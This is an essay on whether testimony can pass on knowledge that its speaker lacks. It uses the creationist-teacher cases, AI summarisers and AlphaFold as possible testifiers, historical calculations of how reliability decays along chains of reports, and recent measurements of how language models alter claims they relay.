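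Unreliable sources nearby can also keep someone from gaining knowledge from a reliable one. In a case of Peter Graham's, the military orders every reporter in a small country to announce the president's assassination whatever happens. All but one agree. The assassination succeeds, the honest reporter witnesses it and reports it, and a passer-by happens to pick up that reporter's newspaper. Graham denies that the passer-by knows of the assassination, because he could easily have picked another paper. Similarly, someone who opens one of six AI summarisers at random, and happens to get the only one that reads the trial report before answering, does not seem to know what the report found.

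In the cases of George and the newspapers, the source knows, but the hearer could easily have received the same words if they had been false. As Graham and Bachman note, this is a problem for Necessity too. If the hearer needs something besides the speaker's knowledge, that other thing might be enough without it.

### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's creationist teacher is the best-known counterexample to Necessity, and Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, use it as the starting point for harder ones. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade, has believed in creationism on faith since she was very young, but she readily admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks her duty is to present what the evidence best supports, not to impose her faith on her pupils. So she prepares reliable notes from reliable library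 books and tells the class that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils believe her.

Stella does not believe what she has just said. Since knowledge requires belief, she does not know it. But her pupils learned it from her, and they seem to know it as well as any other children who learned it at school. If they do know it, Necessity is false.

Lackey's explanation is that hearers learn from a speaker's words, and the reliability of those words is what matters. In a review that shares its title with Lackey's book, *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) accepts this part of her argument and distinguishes being a reliable believer from being a reliable speaker. Stella is an unreliable believer about human origins but a reliable speaker. On this *generation view*, testimony can produce knowledge that the speaker never had.

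Some defenders of Necessity reply that the pupils merely treat Stella's words as a sign, as a farmer might treat the behaviour of cows as a sign of rain, and so do not learn from testimony. But nothing in the pupils' minds would be different if Stella believed in evolution, so if they would be relying on her in that case, they are relying on her now. Others define "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that came from someone else's knowledge. This makes Necessity true by definition, but leaves open what else people can come to know by being told.

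Robert Audi replies that Stella would teach anything the school required, true or false. In his view, if the pupils rely on her alone, they are lucky that the school required something true, and they do not know what she teaches them. If they also have reason to think that their school requires only truths, they do know it, but not entirely from her testimony. Carter and Nickel answer, following Graham, that by this standard almost nothing children learn in classrooms would count as testimonial knowledge.

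Audi's reply also fits one version of the story better than another. In Lackey's 1999 version, the teacher, Mrs. Smith, covers evolution because her Catholic school requires it. In the 2008 version, the teacher, Stella, follows the evidence out of her own sense of duty. If the evidence had pointed elsewhere, Stella would have taught something else, but Mrs. Smith might not have.

Sebastian Kletzl suggests that Stella does know what she is telling the class, because her real message is that biologists say humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Someone lecturing on Plato's *Parmenides* does not begin every sentence with "Plato says", yet everyone understands that the lecturer is reporting the dialogue. Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science lesson take such statements as plain fact, and that Stella does nothing to correct them. The nurse's patient takes the nurse's statement in much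 the same way. But the nurse could say "according to the summary, the trial found", and then the patient would at least receive a claim that the nurse knows to be true.

### Requiring knowledge only at the start

Paul Faulkner concedes that the teacher case refutes Necessity but thinks the refutation hardly matters. In his view, the pupils get their belief from Stella but their knowledge from the biologists who wrote about human evolution. The transmission view needs the *first-link principle*, which Michael Dummett had already stated: a chain can yield knowledge only if its first speaker has knowledge, whether or not later speakers have it. Lackey's explanation doesn't require the biologists' knowledge, because she thinks it is enough that Stella's words are reliable.

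The difference between the two requirements is easiest to see in a chain with four links. An investigator runs the drug trial and writes a report, an AI summariser summarises it, a pharmacist reads the summary and tells a nurse, and the nurse tells the patient. Each passes on the same claim, that the drug lowered the relapse rate in adults under 65 over 12 weeks. The investigator knows this, but the summariser has no beliefs.

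Under the strict requirement, the pharmacist cannot know the claim from the summariser, because the summariser does not know it. The nurse and the patient cannot know it either, since each relies on a source who does not know. Under the first-link principle, the summariser's lack of knowledge does not by itself prevent the others from knowing. The investigator knows, so the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient may know too, though the principle doesn't guarantee it. If the summariser would have produced the same sentence whatever the trial had found, the pharmacist is like George's friend.

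Defenders of the strict requirement can avoid this problem because their requirement applies only to testimony. If the summary is instead an instrument reading, a pharmacist with good grounds for trusting the summariser can know what the trial found even if the summariser knows nothing. The pharmacist can then pass this knowledge to the nurse by ordinary testimony. People who think that only a knower can transmit knowledge therefore have the most to gain from denying that AI systems testify.

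Carter and Nickel describe a similar human case. Rupert's router has stopped working and he has laryngitis, so he writes down questions for his eight-year-old son Ian to ask the internet provider over the phone. Ian repeats the answers without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the router. Carter and Nickel do not count this as a counterexample to Necessity, because its defenders can say that Ian is acting more like a voice-message machine than a testifier. The first-link principle can account for this case, provided that somebody at the call centre knew about routers.

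Both requirements assume that the claim stays the same along the chain. A summariser that changes a claim becomes the first link for the new claim, because nobody earlier in the chain asserted it. When the summariser turns "lowers the rate of relapse" into "prevents relapse", the patient receives a claim that the investigator never made. The summariser knows nothing, so by the first-link principle the patient cannot know that the drug prevents relapse, even if it does.

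### Chains in which nobody knows

Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, argued that the first-link principle is false as well. Her counterexamples are chains whose first speaker lacks knowledge. In one, the speaker sees well but ignores misleading evidence that her eyes are unreliable. Another, which Graham and Bachman describe from Lackey's later work, involves Bertha, who has a brain lesion that makes her lie about the wild animals she sees. Her surgeon cannot repair it, so he secretly adds a second lesion that makes her misperceive the animals in a matching way. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and lies that it is a deer. Her friend Henry hears from her that there is a deer nearby. Nobody earlier in the chain knew this, but Bertha's reports are about as dependable as anyone's, and Lackey thinks Henry knows it.

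Most readers will feel less sure about Bertha than about Stella. An older example of Graham's adapts the case of the creationist teacher. The original case is consistent with the first-link principle, because the biologists behind the lesson know about evolution, so Graham made the teacher the original source. The creationist Mr. Jones has learned to interpret fossils in order to teach his second-grade class properly. On a field trip he finds a new fossil, correctly works out that the extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells the children. He doesn't believe it himself, partly because he doesn't think the earth is that old. The children are therefore the first to know this fact, if anyone is.

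Carter and Nickel worry that Mr. Jones is not a practising scientist, and their own case is harder to dismiss. A religious foundation gives three excellent physicists unconditional grants. All three hold a religious belief that implies that a certain particle does not exist, and each expects not to find it. One of them observes the particle and submits the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. Stella then teaches it in an elective physics class. Neither she nor the three physicists believe it, and no introductory textbook contains it yet, so her pupils have no knower to depend on. But the result has passed every test that science normally applies.

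The case is far-fetched, but the reasoning behind it seems sound. As Carter and Nickel say, the validity of an experimental method does not depend on what the experimenters believe. It would be strange if the pupils could not know about the particle until one of the physicists lost his faith.

Several philosophers have tried to keep the idea behind the first-link principle while requiring less than knowledge. Stephen Wright requires only that the speaker have a justification for the claim and assert it on that basis, whether or not the speaker believes it. Tyler Burge, in 2013, allowed the knowledge to be spread across the chain. On his view, the children learn about the fossil because others know what such fossils show and Mr. Jones can apply that knowledge. His view resembles Hardwig's suggestion that a community can know what none of its members knows alone. Carter and Nickel suspect it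 is dogmatic to insist that there must be knowledge somewhere in the chain, since instruments can inform their users without knowing anything.

Horvath's repair requires someone in the chain to have had access to a reliable source of knowledge about the matter other than testimony. He illustrates it with René, a French philosopher who is convinced that an evil demon is feeding him illusions. René is tall enough to watch a football match over a wall, and he describes every move to John, who is too short to see it. Although René believes none of what he describes, John still learns how badly his team is playing, because René's eyesight is excellent. The repair also explains the case of the country of the blind, where nobody has access to colours.

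Horvath then constructs a counterexample to his own repair. A unique cosmic event causes Peter, an otherwise perfect informant, to say that sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. Peter has no source of knowledge about this, but saying it aloud makes it true, so Thomas, who believes him, could not easily have been wrong. Horvath thinks the example does not undermine the core of the intuition. Saying that a drug works does not make it work, so the example also gives little cause for concern about medicine.

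A case from Sanford Goldberg has more practical interest, because the hearer's knowledge depends on somebody who says nothing. Every morning Frank pours away any leftover milk and puts the empty carton back in the fridge. One morning, just after he usually does this, his guest Mary sees the carton and tells her son that there is milk. There is, because Frank forgot that he had bought some, but Mary doesn't know it, since the carton is usually empty by then. Frank is in the kitchen and would have spoken up if the carton had been empty, so Goldberg thinks the son knows that there is milk. A pharmacist who reads every AI summary before the nurses do and objects only to the bad ones could protect the nurses in the same way.

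Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, draws the moderate conclusion from such cases that a hearer needs an adequate route from the facts to the belief. Usually a speaker who knows provides this route, but reliable institutions and safeguards in the environment can help to provide it too. This conclusion is vaguer than either principle, and much depends on what counts as "adequate". But it focuses on what the cases suggest matters, which is whether the words would have been different if the facts had been.

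### An AI system in the teacher's place

In a 2025 article in *Social Epistemology*, *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio extends the argument to AI. In the theory of knowledge, a *closure* principle holds that people who know a premise also know what they competently infer from it. A *counter-closure* principle holds that people who know a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must have known the premise. In the version for testimony, if a receiver knows something solely on the basis of a sender's testimony, the sender must know it too. This is Necessity again, with the word "solely" excluding receivers who have another source.

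The principle faces a counterexample even in ordinary inference. In Ted Warfield's example, someone with a 7 p.m. meeting looks at an expensive watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that there is no danger of being late. The time is actually 2:57, so the premise is false, yet the person seems to know the conclusion. Baggio's explanation is that someone who discovered the error could still reach the same conclusion from a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58.

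This helps to answer another defence of Necessity. Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner argue that anyone who relies on a speaker believes that the speaker knows, so if the speaker does not know, the hearer's belief depends on a falsehood and cannot be knowledge. But perhaps the hearer can fall back on a nearby truth too. A nurse who wrongly thinks that the summariser *knows* what the trial found might fall back on the weaker belief that it reports trials accurately, though she would need grounds for that belief.

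Baggio's main example is an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X, which has learned from medical literature, patient records and clinical studies, and has no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, MRI data and medical history. The system suggests that he might have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends confirming this with a test for anti-GAD antibodies. Tom's doctors review the output, come to believe the diagnosis solely on that basis, and eventually confirm it. Treatment improves his symptoms.

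According to Baggio, this case has the same structure as Stella's. In both, a sender conveys information without believing it, and a receiver who has some ground for accepting it, such as the sender's authority or apparent reliability, forms a belief based on it and gains knowledge or understanding. The two senders could even swap places. HealthBot-X could teach the lesson on evolution, and Stella, if she were able to work through Tom's data, could report the diagnosis while privately rejecting it. Baggio concludes that a source may qualify to testify by performing its role well, whatever it believes.

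One obvious objection is that Stella and HealthBot-X are only *conduits*, and the knowledge really comes from Stella's books and Tom's antibody test. Baggio, building on Lackey, replies that the books too might have been written by someone who did not believe them, and they would still be good books. Besides, if Stella had believed in evolution, everyone would credit her with teaching it to the class, and withdrawing the credit just because she doesn't begs the question. The test's raw data mean nothing until someone interprets them, and the doctors would probably not have ordered the test without HealthBot-X's suggestion.

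The reply succeeds against the strict requirement, which is the one Baggio sets out to refute, but it is a weaker defence of the HealthBot-X case. The system indicated only that Tom *might* have the syndrome. It is doubtful that the doctors knew before the test that he had it, and after the test they no longer relied solely on the system. Baggio answers that the doctors gained a basic understanding from the system and then a better one from the test. That seems plausible for understanding why the test was worth doing, but as an example of knowing the diagnosis, the case would be clearer if no test existed.

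### Does a language model do what Stella does?

The comparison with Stella depends on how she chose her words. She went to the library, picked books for their authority, left out her own beliefs, and would have taught something different if the books had been different. Her pupils' knowledge depends on all of this.

A language model answering from its training alone does not choose its sources so deliberately. Learning to predict text does not in itself favour a textbook over a forum post, but developers can select the training material and later reward accurate answers. If they do this well, the model's answers may follow the authoritative sources about as closely as Stella's notes did. However, the developers are partly responsible for that selection, and a user usually cannot tell how well they did it for a particular question.

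A summariser with the trial report in front of it is easier to compare with Stella. Somebody else has chosen the source, and the system only has to stay faithful to it. An AI research agent that searches for papers is closer still because it also chooses its sources, though it might choose them by relevance to the search terms, whereas Stella chose by authority. In each case, we can ask whether the output would have changed if the evidence had been different, without mentioning belief. Developers can test this, for example by giving a summariser two versions of a report with different age limits.

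Audi's worry about obedience applies here too. A system that will write a favourable account of any drug when instructed to resembles Mrs. Smith more than Stella. Its users depend on whoever wrote the instructions, as Mrs. Smith's pupils depend on the school.

Baggio stipulates that HealthBot-X is reliable, so the argument shows only that a reliable system can give people knowledge even if it lacks belief. An example cannot establish whether a given system is reliable enough.

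### When the AI system is the origin

So far the summariser has been a relay, passing on what an investigator already knew. Baggio thinks that AI systems can also be *originators*, which start new chains of knowledge. HealthBot-X is a debatable example, since its suggestion might be a recombination of what doctors had already published. A better example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the three-dimensional structures of proteins, including many that biologists had long been unable to determine. Baggio grants that the structures followed in principle from known physics, but the calculations were beyond human capacity and the laboratory methods were slow and expensive, so nobody knew the structures until AlphaFold produced them.

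If AlphaFold is the first link in a chain of testimony, the first-link principle implies that no biologist who learns a structure from it, or from a colleague who used it, can know that structure. This is hard to accept. One response is to give up the principle, as Lackey would for other reasons. Another is to treat AlphaFold as an instrument, which seems natural because a predicted structure is not a sentence. The first knower is then the biologist who reads the prediction and has good reason to trust it, and testimony begins when that biologist tells somebody else. This preserves the principle but requires the biologist to have evidence that the system is reliable for proteins of that kind. Horvath's repair has less definite implications, because it was written for informants who can see, and it is unclear what it would mean for AlphaFold to have access to a source of knowledge.

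The difference between relaying and originating also affects what people later in the chain can check. A pharmacist who doubts a summary of the drug trial can read the trial report. A newly predicted protein structure has no earlier report to consult, so a biologist who doubts it has to look at how well the system predicted structures that laboratories later measured, or measure this one. Tom's doctors had the antibody test as a check. A single AI summary can also mix the two kinds of claim, reporting the trial's result for adults under 65 in one sentence and, in the next, estimating what it would have been for a patient of 70.

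## How much support is lost as a chain gets longer?

The case of Stella suggests that a link can pass on knowledge without having it, provided that it would have said something different had the facts been different. Real links meet this condition only to a degree. A summariser, the system after it and the nurse after that may each be faithful to their source 19 times in 20, but the patient is exposed to the errors of all three.

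John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, illustrates the problem with a rule of English law. A court would accept an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses. Locke applied the rule to testimony in general, holding that each remove from the original truth weakens the proof. He was arguing against people who thought opinions gain force with age, and who treated a story as certain even if a sensible contemporary of its first teller would have doubted it. Locke replied that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". He seems right that repetition cannot strengthen a claim, except when a link in the chain has its own knowledge of the matter. How much repetition weakens a claim depends on how often each link gets it wrong, and Locke gives no figures.

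### The first calculations

*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous 1699 paper that historians attribute to the English clergyman George Hooper, measures trust in a report by how much money the report is worth. If someone hears that they will receive £1,200, and would give up one-sixth of it to insure against the report being false, the report is worth as much to them as a certain £1,000, or five-sixths of full certainty. If the news passes through a second equally reliable reporter, it is worth five-sixths of £1,000, about £833, and through a third, about £694.

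Hooper noticed that a reporter reduces the value of a report the way a delay reduces the value of a future payment. A reporter with a credibility of 100/106 has the same effect as a year's wait at 6 percent interest, so twelve such reporters halve the report's value. At 100/101, it takes 70 reporters. Hooper thought that a written copy might last a century or two and have a credibility of 100/101, in which case a single line of copies would take 7,000 to 14,000 years to lose half its certainty.

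The Scottish mathematician John Craig published a different rule in the same year, in a Latin treatise that appeared in French in 2011 as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*. Craig assumes that everyone has an equal right to be believed unless there is evidence to the contrary, which seems much like Burge's Acceptance Principle. Support still runs out, because each successive witness adds the same amount of suspicion, equal to a tenth of the support the first historian provided. Suspicion also grows with the square of the time elapsed. On these figures, the story of Christ, told by four historians, would have lost all perceptible support by about the year 800 if people had passed it on only by mouth. In writing it would last until 3150, and Craig inferred that Christ must return before then.

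Craig's only support for the figure of one-tenth is his opinion that it is not far from the truth. His subtraction also gives the twelfth witness a value below zero, whereas Hooper's multiplication always gives a value above zero. But Hooper wrongly concludes that once the certainty has fallen to half, the report is as likely to be true as false.

Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, treats Hooper's work as the simplest example of an alternative to the usual Bayesian way of combining evidence. In Shafer's example, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, reports that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, a limb fell, but one may have fallen even if she isn't. Her report therefore gives 0.9 support to the claim and 0, not 0.1, to its denial. Similarly, Hooper's figure of one half is the chance that every reporter was faithful. The claim may or may not be true in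 the other half of cases, so this figure alone doesn't yet set the odds for a bet.

### Hume's printers and copyists

Calculations like these seem to cast doubt on facts that nobody doubts, such as the existence of Julius Caesar. Reports of him passed through many people before the first historian wrote them down, and they have been copied many times since. This was a particular problem for David Hume, who held that belief is a kind of liveliness that an idea gets from an original impression, and that some of it fades at every step. His answer, in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, is that the steps are all alike. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, and "after we know one we know all of them", so the mind moves along the chain without stopping to doubt each link. Hume admits that if the links were merely probable, every history would eventually lose all its force, but he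 denies that this is the right way to view the chain.

This is plausible as psychology but less convincing as a defence of the evidence, because the resemblance between the links does not make any of them more accurate. If each copyist gets a passage right 95 times in 100, five in a row will all get it right only about 77 times in 100. The evidence for Caesar is safe because copyists can be very accurate and historians have more than one line of copies. If each copyist got a passage wrong only once in 10,000 times, it would come through 100 copyings intact about 99 times in 100.

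Hume's point about resemblance helps anyone who wants to measure a chain. A hospital that passes a text through the same AI system five times has one error rate to find instead of five. But Hume's point also applies to the staff, who may be tempted to stop thinking about steps that all look the same.

### A chain of yes-or-no reports

To calculate the probability that a report is right from Hooper's fraction, we have to specify what a link does when it errs. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether the drug lowered the relapse rate. Suppose each link passes on the answer it received with probability *p*, and otherwise reverses it.

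Let *q* be the probability that the answer is right when it reaches a given link. That link can send on the right answer in two ways. It can receive the right answer and repeat it, with probability *pq*, or receive the wrong answer and reverse it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The sum of the two equals ½ + (2*p* − 1)(*q* − ½), so each link multiplies the distance from one half by 2*p* − 1. If the origin is certainly right, the distance starts at ½, and after *n* links:

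Probability that the final report is right = (1 + (2*p* − 1)^*n*) / 2

Probability that no link erred = *p*^*n*

If a chain has five links that are each right 95 percent of the time, 2*p* − 1 is 0.9. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives about 0.590, so the final report is right with probability 0.795. The chance that no link erred is lower, about 0.774, because the final report is also right when two or four links err and their reversals cancel out.

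How confident the patient should be after hearing "yes" depends on how probable it already was that the drug works, so the patient should not just adopt the figure of 0.795. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. It is 0.95/0.05, or 19, for one link and 0.795/0.205, or about 3.9, for five. Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If one drug in ten works, the odds start at 1 to 9. A yes through one link then raises the probability that the drug works to about 68 percent, while a yes through five links raises it only to about 30 percent.

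The same result is easier to see by counting. Out of 1,000 drugs, 100 work. After five links, about 80 of those 100 get a favourable report, but so do about 184 of the 900 that don't work, because there are so many more of them. Only about 80 of the 264 favourable reports are right.

The table gives the probability that the final yes-or-no report is right for other chains.

| Accuracy of each link | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
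|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.834 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.795 | 0.674 | 0.561 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.664 | 0.554 | 0.506 |

Twenty links that are each right nine times in ten do hardly better than a coin.

### When there are many possible answers

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace got a very different number for the same chain of twenty witnesses. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) puts the probability of an incident reported through the chain at less than 1/8. Laplace compares the loss to looking at an object through panes of glass, where the object is distinct through one pane but a fairly small number of panes hides it.

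The general formula in Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages* explains the difference. Somebody draws one ticket from an urn of *N* numbered tickets, and a chain of witnesses passes on the number. A witness who departs from what the last one said picks at random from the other *N* − 1 tickets. An earlier error therefore gets corrected only if a later witness happens to pick the ticket that was really drawn, which has a chance of 1 in *N* − 1. If all *n* witnesses are right with probability *p*, then:

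Probability that the final report is right = 1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × ((*Np* − 1)/(*N* − 1))^*n*

With two tickets, this is the yes-or-no formula. As the number of tickets grows, lucky corrections become rarer and the result approaches *p*^*n*, which is about 0.12 for Laplace's twenty witnesses. For the chain of five links at 0.95, the result is 0.795 with two tickets, 0.781 with four and 0.774 with a thousand.

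Testimony provides much more support when there are more possible answers, although these figures make it look as if it provides slightly less. Before anyone speaks, the chance that number 79 came out of an urn of 1,000 is 0.1 percent, and after five links have reported it, the chance is 77 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 3,400, compared with 3.9 for a yes or no. It is so much higher because a chain that has gone wrong could report any of the other numbers, so it would seldom report 79 by mistake. Even with twenty witnesses, the chance is about 12 percent, more than a hundred times what it was before anyone spoke. The yes-or-no chain ends at a higher probability, 0.506, but provides almost no evidence.

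A later chapter of the *Essay* makes a similar comparison with a single witness who deceives one time in ten. If the witness announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers, the report is true with probability 9/10. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces white, the probability is 9/1008, less than 1 percent. The results differ because a lying witness can choose among 999 false numbers in the first case, but can only say "white" after seeing a black ball in the second.

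The loss of support therefore depends on whether errors are spread across many wrong answers or concentrated on one. Laplace also imagines a witness who has staked money on number 79 and who, when lying, would name it one time in nine. The probability that his report of 79 is true then drops from 90 percent to 7.5 percent. Honest mistakes can also concentrate on one answer because, as Laplace notes, a witness will more easily confuse the drawn ticket with one that resembles it. He thought it would be very difficult to express such considerations in a formula.

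A summary of a drug trial could go wrong in thousands of ways, but many summarisers could independently make the same error. For example, "prevents relapse" is an obvious simplification of "lowers the rate of relapse in adults under 65 over 12 weeks". To the extent that summarisers make the same error, the sentence the patient hears is more like the announcement of a white ball than the report of a numbered ticket. We would have to measure how much language models' errors cluster in this way.

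In both of Laplace's cases, as the chain grows without end, the claim's probability returns to what it was before anyone spoke. This is why Hooper's even bet is wrong. If one drug in ten works, an endless chain of careless reports leaves the probability that a drug works at 10 percent, because the reports are no longer evidence for or against it.

### Why a relay cannot add information

Locke's remark about the first original has a simple justification. Suppose the nurse has both the extract from the trial report and the AI summary made from it. Anyone with the extract could feed it to the summariser and get a summary of the same kind, without access to the trial. So any information about the trial in the summary was already in the extract. The summariser can lose some of that information but can't add to it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and it holds for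 any relay whose output depends on the facts only through the message it received.

Some relays do have another source of evidence. If an extract gives the age limit as 6.5 years, a language model trained on a great deal of medical writing may detect the misplaced decimal point and restore the 65, using evidence that the extract lacked. The same training can do harm when a trial finds something unusual, because the model may replace the true result with the usual one.

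Relays can still be useful despite the inequality. A patient who cannot read a trial report may learn a great deal from a plain-language summary, even though it contains less information. The argument that relays are useless assumes a reader who can extract everything from the original, and few patients can. However, a well-written summary may also make its reader more confident than the report would have made an expert, and nothing in the relay justifies the extra confidence.

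### What the formulas assume

The yes-or-no formula assumes that all links are equally accurate, that they err independently, and that we know their error rates. It also assumes that a link is as likely to turn a no into a yes as a yes into a no.

When links differ in reliability, we multiply together each link's own value of 2*p* − 1 instead of raising one value to a power. Length by itself is a poor guide to how much support is lost. Ten links that are each right 99 percent of the time deliver the right answer with probability 0.909, while two links, one right 99 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, deliver it with probability 0.696. A single careless rewrite can do more damage than a long series of careful ones, and the good links around it cannot make up for it. The weak link's position in the chain does not affect the result.

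When links' errors are not independent, a chain can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose 5 trial reports in 100 are so badly written that every link misreads them, while every link handles the other 95 perfectly. Each link is still right 95 percent of the time, but 95 chains in 100 contain no error, instead of 77. Shared blind spots are therefore less of a problem in a serial chain than independence would suggest, though they are a serious problem when several sources agree. In other cases, one error makes the next more likely, and the formula overstates the chain's reliability. For example, once a summary has dropped the age limit, the next writer has no reason to mention age and may well write "patients" where the report had "adults under 65".

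Not knowing the error rates matters more as the chain gets longer. If a hospital believes that each link is right 95 percent of the time and the true figure is 90 percent, it overestimates the reliability of one link by 5 percentage points and that of a five-link chain by 13, since the chain's true probability of being right is 66.4 percent. An error rate measured on news stories may be a poor estimate for clinical trials, and the end user often doesn't know how many links there were.

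The assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions is probably the least realistic one for summaries of research. Suppose that each link passes on a report that a drug works correctly 95 percent of the time, but turns a report that a drug does not work into a favourable one 30 percent of the time, because positive results make better summaries. After five links, a drug that works gets a favourable report 87 percent of the time, and a drug that does not work gets one 76 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, so a patient who initially thought the drug had a 10 percent chance of working should raise that to about 11 percent after a favourable report. Anyone who tested this chain only on drugs that work would think it was fairly reliable.

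### Copying and rewording

Hooper's separate rates for speech and writing reflect a real difference between links that copy a passage and links that reword it. Copying word for word is easy, and computers do it almost perfectly. Copying errors mostly scatter across many possible wrong versions, as in the urn of numbered tickets, and many produce nonsense that the next reader will notice. A person or program that rewords a passage has to decide what it means and which parts to keep, and a mistake there usually produces another sensible sentence that raises no suspicion.

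Even verbatim copying can mislead. Locke blames bad quotations partly on "mistake of his meaning", and someone can quote a sentence exactly but leave out the previous one, which limits its scope. If an AI research agent accurately copies only the headline result, the nurse still does not learn who was in the trial.

Hooper also distinguishes between a whole narrative and its parts. If a reporter has five-sixths credibility for a story with six equally notable details, and a failure is equally likely to fall on any of them, the reporter's credibility for a single detail is 35/36. After five such reporters, the whole story keeps 40 percent of its certainty and the single detail keeps 87 percent. This is encouraging for a patient who needs only one fact. But the calculation assumes that failures fall on details at random, and a summariser designed to be brief will drop a qualification before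 the main result.

The arrangement of a chain can matter more than the accuracy of its links. Suppose each of five AI systems receives the original passage along with the previous system's summary, but writes its own summary from the passage alone. Errors in the first four summaries then don't affect the fifth, which depends only on how well the fifth system reads the passage. In the yes-or-no example, accuracy would stay near 0.95 instead of falling to 0.795. This works only if each system goes back to the passage, and having a summary available makes it easy to rely on that instead.

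### Does justification decline too?

A falling probability weakens the patient's justification only if the two are connected, and philosophers disagree about how. Fred Dretske held that knowledge is belief caused by information. As Jaeger (2004) explains, Dretske thought a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. On this view, support doesn't decline gradually as a chain gets longer. A chain of any length can pass on knowledge if every link is perfect, but the information is lost as soon as one link leaves any chance of error.

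Dretske's reason was that any probability below 1 would interrupt the flow of information. The third link could carry information about the second, and the fourth about the third, yet the fourth would carry less information about the origin than either step suggests. Dretske called the requirement that information survive such steps the "xerox principle". Patrick Suppes replies in *Probability and Information* that we should expect information to decay in the real world. That seems right, and it fits the court's refusal to accept a copy of a copy. In any case, Dretske's standard is too strict for justification, because even a false belief can be justified.

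A more moderate proposal is that justification requires a probability above some threshold, say 0.9. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely at first and that every link is right 95 percent of the time. The probability is 0.95 after one link, 0.905 after two and 0.865 after three. The third person in line is therefore not justified, even though that person has as much reason to trust the second as the second had to trust the first. Craig had a version of this idea. He thought that the probability of an old story never quite vanishes but becomes too small for the mind to perceive. But nothing makes 0.9, or any other threshold, the right place to stop, and a slightly different choice would justify one person more or fewer.

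It may be better to say that justification comes in degrees, so a hearer can be justified in holding a belief with some confidence but not with more. On this view, the patient who began at 10 percent and heard a yes through five links is justified in being about 30 percent confident. Support doesn't suddenly end at any point in the chain. But links rarely pass on how confident a hearer should be in a claim. The nurse says that the drug lowers the rate of relapse without saying that she is 80 percent sure of it, and the summary gave her no such figure. If every link treats what it hears as settled whenever the previous link seems good enough, each step looks reasonable and nobody notices how much support has been lost by the end.

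Both proposals leave open whose probability counts. Suppose the patient reasonably assumes that the nurse read the trial report herself. Adding four hidden links between the report and the nurse makes her words a less reliable guide to the trial, but the patient has no reason to suspect those links. The patient is now more likely to be wrong, but is as justified as before if justification depends on the believer's evidence. If it depends instead on the reliability of the process, the patient has lost some justification without noticing.

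Burge's notion of entitlement falls between these answers because it depends on reliability in normal conditions. A patient at the end of an unusually long chain keeps the entitlement. But if most of what nurses say starts to pass through five imperfect links, such chains become normal, and patients could lose the entitlement even though nurses sound the same as before.

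## What happens to claims when language models pass them on?

The formulas for serial chains need an error rate for each link, and the 95 percent in the examples was an assumption. Researchers have begun to measure what language models do to the claims they relay. Their results range from almost no loss after six steps to the loss of two-thirds of the details after a hundred, and much of the difference seems to come from the researchers' instructions to the models.

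Passing a claim on can damage it in several ways. A summary of the drug trial might leave out the number of patients (lost content) or turn 12 weeks into 12 months (changed content). Leaving out "under 65" also loses content, but because it drops a qualification, the remaining claim is broader than the trial supports. If the summary cites a paper that does not contain the result, the reference to the source is broken. Few studies measure all of these.

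### From model to model

In four experiments from 2026, each model received only the previous step's output. The most recent experiment used single claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, told each model to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one but gave it nothing to verify the claim against. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used handover notes containing twelve facts, such as a deadline or a person's role, and told each model to reissue the whole note.

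Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked models to edit real documents from 52 professional fields and then undo the edit, so a perfect model would restore each original exactly. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, started with a 195-word news story and asked each model to share "the important parts".

| Experiment | Models | Steps | What survived |
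|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Dou, November | One small model throughout | 5 | Same meaning in 63% of cases |
| Cao and Dou, November | Five different small models | 5 | Same meaning in 31% of cases |
| Zeng, July | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 6 | At least 97% of facts |
| Zeng, July | Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model | 6 | 61–82% of facts |
| Laban and colleagues, April | GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 72–81% of content |
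| Ghafouri and Ferrara, February | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 100 | About 9 of 26 details |

The percentages suggest that a capable model can copy faithfully when copying is the task, though they measure different things and so don't rank the models. When Zeng's instruction also asked for every number and name word for word, DeepSeek's notes still contained all twelve facts after six steps. Making the model analyse the note before reissuing it produced longer messages but hardly affected accuracy. Zeng concludes that severe loss requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. But the handover notes were easy to copy because their facts were mostly independent of one another, whereas the age limit in the drug trial changes what the main result means.

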